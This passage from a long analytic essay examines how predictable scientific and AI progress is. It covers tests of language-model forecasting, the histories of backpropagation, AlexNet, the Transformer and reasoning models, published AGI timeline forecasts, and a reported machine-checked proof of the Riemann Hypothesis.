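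A language model, GPT-4o, turned each paper's summary into up to five questions: whether the result would appear by a certain month, whether a slightly altered version of it would appear, which of four approaches would succeed, how to solve the problem, and when the result would appear. One paper, which appeared in December 2025, described drugs that strengthened pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with a cutoff of August 2025, chose the wrong approach and predicted that the result would appear in November 2029.

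GPT-5.4 picked the right approach in 79.2 per cent of questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When predicting whether a result would appear, it scored 49.1 per cent, no better than a coin toss. The dates it predicted were 9.5 months late on average, and only 54.4 per cent of them fell within two years of the actual date.

The lateness is partly a result of how the test works, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for Mill's view that the direction of progress is predictable but its pace is not. Every result in the test had appeared by March 2026, so the test leaves out any advance that GPT-5.4 might have predicted by then but that did not happen. A perfect forecaster considering a hundred possible advances, each with a constant rate and an average wait of ten years, would correctly give each one an even chance of happening within seven years. About six of them would happen in the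 next seven months. If a test included only those six, she would look more than six years late on every one, even though her forecasts were correct.

GPT-5.4 also dated some results too early. Half of its dates were more than 6.5 months late, and 22.5 per cent were within six months of the correct date. That leaves about 27 per cent that were more than six months early, unless some answers contained no usable date. All the results in its main test appeared between September 2025 and March 2026, so dates that early fall in the period its training data covered. The model seems to have dated many new results as if they were already known, which is a different error from underestimating the pace of progress.

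Wu and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that answers every question with the average date of the test results. They scored dates from 0 to 1, with 1 for the exact month. The rule scored 0.857 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.270. No forecaster could have used the rule, because it requires knowing when the results appeared. The rule does well because the results all appeared within seven months. For the same reason, the best score among the six models, 0.500, is not much of an achievement. It went to LLaMA 3.3, an older model that repeatedly gave dates around the middle of 2025, which happened to be near the middle of its test period.

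A further experiment helps to separate forecasting from other difficulties. The team let models search the web, either without restriction or only for material from before their cutoff. These are GPT-5.4's scores on 123 papers that appeared after its cutoff:

| Question | No search | Earlier material only | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it appear? | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| Which approach? | 82% | 77% | 92% |
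| When? (0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

With an unrestricted search, the model could look up the paper itself. It could then almost always identify which approach had worked, and its predicted dates were much more accurate, but its score for predicting whether a result would appear barely changed. If a model does little better than chance on that question when the answers are available online, its low score without them is poor evidence about forecasting.

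The problem may be the altered questions. One real paper reported that, in certain catalysts, interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effects of the oxide underneath. The altered question asked whether a method would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometres. The paper's summary does not mention that size, so the right answer counted as "no", but the summary does not rule it out either, and another laboratory might have shown it. Questions like this test a reader's ability to spot an added detail more than the ability to foresee a result.

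The dates are a better test. Access to the earlier literature raised the model's score only from 0.24 to 0.31 (the middle column), compared with 0.75 when the model could find the paper. Most of the information it needed to date these results was either missing from the published literature or there in a form it could not use. Some of that information was probably in laboratory notebooks and papers awaiting publication, since the test uses the date a result became public, not the date somebody obtained it.

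People did better than GPT-4o at forecasting 100 advances in artificial intelligence when given the same earlier evidence. They were right 73 per cent of the time about whether a result would appear, compared with 52.5 per cent for GPT-4o, and 67 per cent of the time about the approach, compared with 40 per cent. Their date score was 0.65, against 0.54. But they took part after many of the results had come out. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but this would not exclude every result they had half heard about. GPT-4o also had the earliest knowledge cutoff of the six models, so the comparison gives little evidence of how people would do against GPT-5.4 or anything newer.

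### An approach is not an order

Even the high score for approaches does not bear on the half of Mill's claim that it seems to support, because choosing the approach that solved a problem does not require knowing which advances had to come first. A chemist might correctly expect a new catalyst to work by a certain mechanism and have no idea whether it will come before or after a better battery.

The questions were also easier than real forecasting, because each listed four approaches, one of which had worked, and models did not have to predict whether anyone would solve the problem. When GPT-5.4 proposed its own solution, it scored 5.04 out of 10 overall and only 3.3 for how well the proposal matched what the researchers had done. A model might also sometimes have recognized the right option by its style, because it came from the paper while GPT-4o wrote the wrong ones.

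A fair test of Mill would take pairs of advances and ask which comes first. It would need to run for decades, because most prerequisites take longer than seven months to matter. It should also include pairs in which neither advance has happened, or the problem of the perfect forecaster would return. Wu and colleagues have begun to collect questions whose answers nobody knows yet, which avoids part of this problem. They report that all their models predicted too late a date for one of them, about a test score that AI systems reached within weeks. But the first questions to resolve are bound to be ones where events moved quickly, so the early results from such a collection will also make forecasters' dates look too late.

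### Which ideas will meet

Forecasts of which ideas will be linked come somewhat closer to predicting the order of progress. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) treats research topics as points in a network and joins two when enough papers in a year mention both. Its program uses the shape of the network, especially whether two topics share uncommon neighbours, to estimate which pairs will be joined one to five years later.

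The program was tested on quantum computing, robotics, advanced materials and neural implants. Given one pair of topics that would be linked and one that would not, it ranked the right pair higher about 95 to 97 per cent of the time, and did almost as well five years ahead as one year ahead. This task is easier than it sounds. For the longer forecasts, the most useful clue was whether the two topics were already linked, so much of the success comes from predicting that existing links will last.

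Most pairs of topics are also never joined, so false alarms are common even with a good ranking. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 pairs will be joined, and that a program finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 12 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 real links and nearly 12,000 false ones, so only about one in fourteen of its suggestions would be correct. A program with those rates could have a ranking score in the range that Maillart and colleagues report.

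The future strength of a link was harder to predict. In quantum computing, the typical error grew from 57 per cent after one year to 82 per cent after five. Errors grew fastest in robotics and quantum computing, where the number of papers was rising by 15 to 23 per cent a year, and stayed fairly steady in the two slower-growing fields. Rapid growth changes the conditions a forecast relies on, and Popper saw this dependence on conditions as the weakness of trends.

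Maillart and colleagues say they forecast precursors of breakthroughs rather than breakthroughs themselves. In their view, a breakthrough requires ideas to be combined, but only some combinations lead to one. They have not yet tested whether the links they predict between ideas lead to important work. A forecaster could therefore know that physicists will soon write about two ideas together without knowing whether a breakthrough will follow, or in which decade.

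### The papers that nobody would have guessed

Important work may be particularly hard to foresee. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the *perplexity* of more than two million papers. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a low probability to the wording of a paper's summary. They used five models and scored only papers published after each model's training data ended. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores relatively little, which suggests that the scores reflect more than style.

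In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers appeared more often than others in the most prestigious journals. Prize-winning conference papers also had higher perplexity than the rest, as did work that *Nature*, *Physics World* and *Chemical & Engineering News* chose as highlights of 2024. Under one model, ordinary research articles averaged 9.15 and the three sets of highlights averaged between 11 and 12.3, but articles that were later retracted averaged 12.09. High-perplexity papers were also more common in the least prestigious journals, and in the arts and humanities the link with prestige was reversed.

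An improbable paper is more likely than an ordinary one to be a breakthrough, but also more likely to be a failure. Zhang and Evans say that surprise alone does not predict success. Their method works only on papers that already exist, so it cannot forecast when one will appear.

For forecasting, the finding is mainly a reason to be cautious about the other tests. If the most important results are the ones that earlier writing makes look least likely, a method that predicts typical papers well may do worse on breakthroughs. CUSP drew most of its questions from leading journals, but few of its 4,760 results will turn out to be breakthroughs. A model that picks the right approach four times out of five for results like these might score much lower on the few that change a field.

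## What set the dates of AI's advances so far

In 1977 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and the Einsteins first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years (Muehlhauser 2016). Taken seriously, his remark implies that progress depended first on a few rare minds, and then on money and machines. Four later advances, all involving neural networks, provide a test of this claim. Neural networks are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Training a network means showing it examples and changing the weights until it makes fewer mistakes.

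### Backpropagation

Backpropagation works out how to change a network's weights. It starts from the error in the network's answer and goes backwards through the layers, calculating how much a small change in each weight would have changed that error. One backward pass does this for every weight, whereas nudging the weights one at a time takes as many trials as there are weights.

As Liu recounts in *backstory of backpropagation*, backpropagation rests on the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. Control theorists in the 1950s already used a close relative of the method to find the best path for a moving object. Seppo Linnainmaa described the algorithm in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, as a tool for tracking rounding errors. Paul Werbos developed it for neural networks at Harvard in about 1971. David Rumelhart found it again in San Diego in 1982, and Yann LeCun and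 David Parker each published it in 1985. Geoffrey Hinton, whose 1986 paper with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams made the algorithm famous, wrote in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented it (Synced, 2020).

Five discoveries in sixteen years average about one every three years. Without Rumelhart, the discovery would have come about three years later, from LeCun and Parker. This multiple discovery is much better documented than most on Merton's list, and probably no single inventor was indispensable to it.

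It is harder to explain why nobody found backpropagation in the 1960s. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years trying to train a network with two adjustable layers, and Widrow recalled that they "would have given our eye teeth" for something like it. But they used units that jump between two values, as biologists then thought real neurons did, and backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. Liu is puzzled that all the pioneers made the same choice, and his first guess is bad luck. Whatever the reason, a shared assumption lowers everyone's discovery rate, so doubling the number of researchers would not have helped much if all the new ones had made it too.

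Individuals also delayed backpropagation after its discovery. Werbos's committee at Harvard doubted that it would work, and later told him that it was too simple for a doctorate. Marvin Minsky refused to back him on the grounds that everybody knew a neuron sends ones and zeros. When Rumelhart told Hinton about the method in 1982, Hinton explained why it would fail and kept working on a rival method. He returned to backpropagation only after the rival method had disappointed him for more than a year. None of his ten students would program it, so he did it himself in a weekend.

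If Minsky had supported Werbos, backpropagation might have spread a decade earlier, much as Nägeli's support might have spread Mendel's work sooner. It is unclear how much an earlier spread would have helped. Minsky later said that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for the method, and he had a point, since even in the 1980s researchers complained about how long it took.

### AlexNet

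In the ImageNet contest, teams entered programs that labelled photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25 per cent wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton in Toronto got 16.4 per cent wrong, while every other team still got more than 25 per cent wrong.

Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* points out that AlexNet differed little from the networks LeCun had built in the 1990s to read handwriting, except in size. LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000 weights, and AlexNet had 60 million. A network that large needed much faster chips and far more labelled pictures. The chips were graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia made for video games and opened to other uses in 2006 with a platform called CUDA. The pictures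 came from Fei-Fei Li, whose team finished the ImageNet collection of 14 million labelled images in 2009. Li had planned to pay students to label them and calculated that this would take more than 18 years, but her team finished in two years by using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks.

The last major prerequisite arrived only three years before the breakthrough, which suggests that the discovery rate was high by then. The contest also left a record of people who tried and failed, which Merton said historians rarely have. ImageNet's slides for 2012 list 107 registrations and 30 submissions. Hinton's team was the first in any year to enter a deep neural network (one with many layers). Most specialists in computer vision had given up on neural networks, and some researchers joked that putting the term in a paper's title made a conference more likely to reject it.

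But some groups that were close did not enter the contest. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and his colleagues in Lugano won a competition to recognise traffic signs, using networks of LeCun's type trained on GPUs. In June 2012 a team at Google trained an even larger network on 16,000 processor cores and beat earlier results on the full ImageNet collection. Either group could probably have done what the Toronto team did, though according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, Krizhevsky spent a year refining his network before it worked so well.

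AI Impacts calculated that AlexNet's jump equalled three years of progress at the earlier pace when measured by error rate, four years by the logarithm of that rate and six by its reciprocal. These figures are uncertain because the earlier trend covers only two years. They are also estimates of how long the older methods might have taken to catch up, which would matter only if nobody else had tried a deep network. Researchers in Lugano and at Google were already working on deep networks, so a delay of one or two years without the Toronto team seems more likely.

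Li may have been harder to replace. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", but she kept going for more than two years while the project strained her budget. A group at MIT also wanted more data and in 2008 had collected some 80 million very small pictures, but it took the labels from search engines and did not pay people to check them. Without ImageNet, the Toronto team could still have trained a large network quickly, but it would have had no public collection good enough to show what the network could do. A forecaster who counted neural-network researchers in 2007 would have missed Li, because she was hardly thinking about neural networks.

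Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia, took a risk with CUDA, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. But he was not aiming at neural networks, and researchers had trained small ones on graphics chips before CUDA existed, though with more difficulty. Demand for video games would have kept making the chips faster, and that demand looks much more like a general cause than Huang's decision does.

### The Transformer

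In the mid-2010s, most language programs read a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary of what they had read. The leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from the 1990s. In June 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer. It takes in all the words at once and uses a calculation called attention to determine how much each word should affect the interpretation of every other. The Transformer doesn't have to process the words in order, so a GPU can do most of the work in parallel.

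Attention was the main prerequisite for the Transformer, and Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had added it to a translation program in 2014. By 2017, researchers in Edinburgh, and others at IBM and in Montreal, had let the words of a single sentence attend to each other but had kept the LSTM. In May 2017, a month before the Transformer appeared, a team at Facebook published a translation system that used attention and avoided reading word by word by using convolution, the technique in LeCun's networks. The remaining step was to rely almost entirely on attention. With so many people this close, someone else would probably have taken that step within a year or two, but nobody is known to have taken it independently.

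According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, Jürgen Schmidhuber traces the Transformer to a network he published in 1991. If the two are the same invention, it took 26 years for somebody to repeat it. But computers in 1991 could not have trained a useful language model with either design. As with the steamboat, the length of the delay depends on how loosely one describes the invention.

### Models that reason at length

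In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The prerequisites were a good language model, problems whose answers a computer could check, and the 2022 finding by Google researchers that models do better when a prompt shows them how to work step by step.

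The Chinese company DeepSeek showed a model similar to o1 in November 2024 and published its R1 model, with an account of the method, in January 2025. DeepSeek already knew that o1 worked, so the four-month gap was not a near tie between independent discoverers, even though it was shorter than the gap between Newton and Leibniz. If a laboratory thinks an approach has one chance in ten of succeeding and would use up half a year's computing budget, it may sensibly do something else. Once a rival succeeds, the chance is close to certainty and the laboratory starts the same week. If it finishes four months later, that gap shows how long the work takes, not how long the laboratory would otherwise have waited before trying.

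Rivals' publications from before o1's release in September 2024 are better evidence. In 2022, a group at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own successful chains of reasoning. In February 2024, DeepSeek described the form of reinforcement learning it later used for R1, and applied it to mathematics. So others were already working on similar methods, and some of them might have reached the same result within a year or so. That is a guess, because o1's release ended their independent search.

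The same problem affects wider comparisons. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026, the best models whose weights anyone can download have been four months behind the best models whose weights are kept private. These gaps show how quickly followers catch up. Followers know what is possible and can often study the leaders' papers and products, so an independent discoverer who had not already started would usually need longer.

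### Computing power and the changing leaders

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument for general causes in AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods that build in what people know about a subject. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Sutton traced all this to the falling cost of computation. If he is right, the date of an advance should depend more on that cost than on who the researchers are.

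AlexNet fits this well, since LeCun's design needed hardware that came only later. But Sutton's argument is mainly about which kind of method wins, and he says that the breakthrough "eventually arrives" without giving a date. He also writes that speech recognition improved when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Backpropagation and the Transformer are such means, and somebody had to find them. Sutton says that in Go, learning by self-play mattered as well as search, so faster chips alone don't explain the twenty years between computers' victories at chess and Go.

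The top score on Epoch's index has kept rising while the leading model has kept changing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for so long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. Over that period the best score rose by about 15 points a year, or about 2 points every seven weeks. Removing a typical leading model from the record would therefore delay the best score by about seven weeks.

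The model with the second-longest lead was o1, at just over three months. Removing it from the chart leaves a gap of three months, but the delay might have been longer if o1 had never existed. The companies whose models overtook it had learned from its success, and without it some of those models might have come much later. The changes of lead therefore show that no company is essential to using the current methods, but they are weak evidence about who was essential to finding them. Companies also hire each other's staff and buy the same chips, so their searches for new methods are far from independent.

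Epoch AI found that the pace nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards, and that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. However, the reasoning model o1 appeared five months after the estimated change. If the idea behind these models did speed up every company, the smooth line since then doesn't show that ideas don't matter.

### A few large ideas

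*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training language models about 20,000 times more efficient over nine years. It attributed a factor of seven to the Transformer, equal to nearly two years of that progress. By this estimate, most of the gain came from many other improvements.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested algorithmic improvements by undoing them one at a time in a small modern Transformer and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the computation. Together, including the switch from an LSTM to a Transformer, they made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

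They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. If the trend continued up to the computing budgets of 2023, the advantage would be 352-fold, or 72 per cent of all the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Another large share came from Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a budget between a bigger network and more text.

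These results depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, about half as many as AlexNet. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Still, their figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a large idea is worth. They take the budgets of notable models to have grown 4.1-fold a year, so a gain of *g* equals log *g* / log 4.1 years of growth:

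| Advance | Estimated gain | Equivalent growth in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, estimate from published models | 7× | 1.4 years |
| Transformer, at 2017 budgets | 77× | 3.1 years |
| Transformer, at 2023 budgets | 352× | 4.2 years |
| Chinchilla scaling, at 2023 budgets | 3.7× | 0.9 years |
| Reasoning models | 10× | 1.6 years |

The last row uses an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite from other researchers, and it ignores the extra cost of running a model that writes so much before it answers. On these figures, language models would have been one to four years behind without the Transformer. This assumes that budgets would have grown just as fast, which is doubtful because investors were paying for results. Even so, the figures suggest that more computing power can largely make up for a missing idea.

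The table measures the value of ideas, and an idea can be very valuable even if other groups are about to have it. But Gundlach and colleagues make one point that favours individuals. An improvement that shows its full value only at large scale will look modest in a cheap experiment, so somebody has to spend a lot of money before there is good evidence for it. Few people are in a position to do that, and fewer are willing. Their decision is among the special causes that Mill called the accident of position.

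Hinton credits Sutskever with deciding that the Toronto team should try ImageNet. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, which bet heavily on larger language models when few others did. He may have had rare judgement, but the first success may also have put him where the second was likely to happen.

### What high pay shows

Within months of AlexNet's success, Google paid $44 million for a company that consisted of little more than Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. The price shows that Google thought substitutes were scarce at the time, but it doesn't prove that a few researchers set the pace of the field. An employer pays to be ahead of its rivals, and even a short lead can be worth a great deal. If being first brings a company an extra $10 million a day, a researcher who gets it there three months early is worth about $900 million to it, even though the advance would have come only three months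 later without her. Because Google made its offer after AlexNet's success, the price also reflects a result that everyone could see and is not an independent measure of the researchers' ability.

### The date that depended most on individuals

Of the four dates, AlexNet's seems to have depended most on particular people, and more on Li than on the three-person Toronto team. Without the Toronto team, the advance would probably have come a year or two later. Without ImageNet, it might have come three or four years later, because a rival data set would have taken years of tedious work, and there was little reason to begin until somebody had shown that so much data was useful. The evidence for the shorter delay is fair, since it includes a public contest and at least two groups with similar methods. The estimate of the longer delay is a judgement, since nobody else is known to have been building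 such a data set.

Backpropagation has the best evidence of the four, and that evidence suggests its date didn't depend on any one discoverer. Other groups came close to the Transformer, so it would probably have arrived only slightly later without its inventors, but no independent version exists to confirm this. The date of reasoning models is the hardest to judge. Without OpenAI, they could have arrived a few months later or much later, and we can't tell which from how quickly others followed.

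## Applying the distinction to forecasts of AI

A forecaster of AI has to judge whether the field still needs another idea as important as backpropagation or the Transformer and, if so, how long it will take to arrive. Most current forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost every kind of intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody knows whether the methods companies already use are enough to build one. Forecasters handle this uncertainty differently, and some leave it out.

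### What forecasters assume about missing ideas

For decades, forecasters usually predicted when AGI would arrive by extending a trend in computing power. They estimated how much computation a human brain does, then looked for the year when a computer that powerful would be affordable. Muehlhauser reviewed such forecasts in 2016 and gave them very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software, not hardware, to hold the field back. Some forecasters added years for the difficulty of software, but as far as he could tell, they had guessed how many.

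Epoch AI later built a model called the Direct Approach, which bases its forecast on scaling laws instead of the brain. Scaling laws describe how an AI system's errors fall as its training computation grows. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the default settings gave a median date of 2036 for AI that transforms society, and a 70 per cent chance of it by 2050. Those settings only extended past trends and were not the overall view of Epoch AI's staff. This kind of model represents new ideas as a steady gain in efficiency, so next year's ideas add about as much as last year's. That is reasonable if progress comes from many small improvements, but not if transformative AI needs one particular idea that nobody has had.

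The Median Group, a small research organisation, built its 2018 model on the assumption that AI progresses by accumulating insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more without more resources. If insights come every three years on average and five are still missing, the average wait is 15 years, or 30 if ten are missing. Historians can try to measure the past rate, but the number still missing is much harder to estimate because nobody can specify an insight before someone has had it.

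Other forecasters list what is missing and give each item a probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay contest entry, gave researchers a 60 per cent chance of inventing the necessary algorithms by 2043. If they did, it gave them a 40 per cent chance of also finding a way for AIs to learn faster than people. If both happened, it gave a 16 per cent chance that running costs would fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. Multiplying those three probabilities alone gives less than 4 per cent. One reader replied that faster learning is not a prerequisite, since people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years and the forecast allowed twenty. Without that step, the product rises to nearly 10 per cent. Including a false prerequisite makes an advance look less likely than it is, while overlooking a real one has the opposite effect.

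A forecaster can use a base rate without knowing which ideas are missing. In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treated the years since the field began in 1956 as a run of failed attempts to build AGI. If the chance of success in the first year was one in 300, a version of Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance after *n* failed years at 1/(300 + *n*). After 70 years the chance for the next year is one in 370, and the chance of success by 2050 is about 6 per cent. Davidson's central estimate was higher, at 8 per cent by 2036, because he also counted attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of computing, which had grown quickly. His method is useful when a forecaster knows little else. It takes no account of what current systems can do, so it would give the same answer whether the field was one step from AGI or a hundred.

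Experts can account for missing ideas when they give a date, but readers cannot see how. Muehlhauser thought the best available survey was a 2014 survey of the most cited living AI scientists, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. When he discussed dates with people, he sometimes changed their minds about one part of their reasoning, but their overall estimates rarely changed. He suspected that their dates had not come from the reasons they gave, and that the same might be true of his own.

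### The dates forecasters give now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) in April and May 2026. The panel defines AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster chose 2047.

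These years leave out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it moves the median later, as it did in the search for a compound that might not exist. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the experts' conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. So the panel's date for an even chance of AGI is closer to 2057 than 2050, if one treats the medians as a single person's answers.

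Much earlier dates come from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its main milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Brendan Halstead, the most cautious about his model's output, gave a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028.

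Their simplest model uses only three numbers, all about *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, estimated that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that the automated coder will arrive when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

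Two other trends led Kokotajlo to nearly the same date. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other is the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls this the time horizon. Kokotajlo takes the agreement as some reason for confidence. But all three quantities have risen because of methods that already work. If replacing programmers completely requires an idea nobody has had, all three trends will agree on a date that is too early.

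The trends have recently outpaced most forecasts. In the spring survey, the panel's median expert expected the best system at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks four times out of five. By 8 May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, AI experts somewhat too slow, and company leaders slightly too fast. Developments that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a good reason to take steep trends seriously, but known methods kept working throughout those 18 months, so the comparison cannot show whether they will keep working all the way to AGI.

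### How far the gap turns on missing ideas

Kokotajlo and the panel's median expert are about twenty years apart, but they are forecasting different events. Kokotajlo is forecasting an automated coder, which only has to replace programmers. The panel is forecasting an AGI that outdoes professionals in every office job at a limited cost, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it does. Lifland and colleagues also forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible, while the panel has to allow for anything that might slow it down.

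The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five by 2030, and its median superforecaster expects this by 2028. Neither appears to expect progress to stop soon. The views differ over how long AGI will take after AI reaches that milestone, which the panel puts at some twenty years.

A search for missing ideas could fill part of that time. If it filled all of it, known methods would produce AGI by 2039 or not at all. The chance that known methods suffice could then be no higher than the panel's implied chance of AGI by 2039, which is about 20 per cent (a quarter of 80 per cent). The chance could be higher if the experts expect known methods to take longer, for instance because some occupations offer little data to learn from.

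People also disagree about how much AI would speed up its own development. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters on this question. METR ran the survey because researchers drew such different conclusions from the same measurements. In the AI Futures Project's model, automated coding speeds up later research. A forecaster who expects little acceleration will forecast AGI later than Kokotajlo does, even if she agrees with him about every missing idea.

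A small poll suggests that researchers can believe AGI needs a missing idea and still expect it soon. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online in early October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results. Of the researchers, 52.4 per cent said that AGI requires a fundamental discovery, while 19.4 per cent thought current methods sufficient. Yet 66 per cent said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent must hold this view and also think that a discovery is required. Some of them may think that somebody has already made the discovery, or expect it soon. The poll used a looser definition of AGI than the panel did, and 103 volunteers may not represent the field.

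Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to hold both views. In April 2026 he listed learning from new experience, memory and reliable reasoning among the problems researchers still have to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Yet in October he predicted AGI by 2028 or 2029. He may think the three problems need only ordinary engineering, or that they need insights that will come quickly. His date alone does not show which, and most published forecasts are equally unclear. Missing ideas probably explain a substantial part of the gap between the panel and Kokotajlo, but nobody can work out how much until forecasters publish the two parts of their estimates separately.

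### An invented example with one missing insight

The following numbers are invented to show how such an estimate could work. A forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that known methods suffice for some target. If they do, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that companies will finish the work within five years. If they do not, the target needs the same work and also one insight, which has a constant discovery rate and an average wait of 15 years. The work and the search for the insight go on at the same time and do not affect each other.

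The chance that somebody finds the insight within five years is 1 − *e*^(−5/15), or 28 per cent. The total chance of reaching the target within five years is then:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.57

If the average wait for the insight were five years, the chance of finding it in time would be 63 per cent and the total would rise to 68 per cent. Keeping the wait at 15 years but raising the chance that known methods suffice from 60 to 80 per cent would give almost the same total. Two forecasters could therefore publish nearly the same number while disagreeing about what the field needs.

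They would find out if nothing arrived. The last column shows how likely it is, after five years without success, that an insight was missing all along:

| Known methods suffice | Average wait for the insight | Success within 5 years | Insight missing, if no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 years | 57% | 72% |
| 60% | 5 years | 68% | 62% |
| 80% | 15 years | 69% | 49% |

In the top row, the chance that an insight is missing has risen from 40 to 72 per cent. After the failure, this forecaster should move her date back much further than the year or two that someone who had simply extended a trend might choose, because most of the remaining probability now depends on a search with an average wait of 15 years.

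### Researchers that money can buy

In Mill's day, nobody could produce another Newton on demand. If an AI system can do the work of an able researcher, a company can run a thousand copies, and the number of able researchers will depend on money and chips, which are general causes that forecasters can measure. Mill's reasoning about murder would then suggest a more regular pace of breakthroughs.

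The most striking evidence that AI can supply such searchers is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He wrote it in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of Lean's core checker exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

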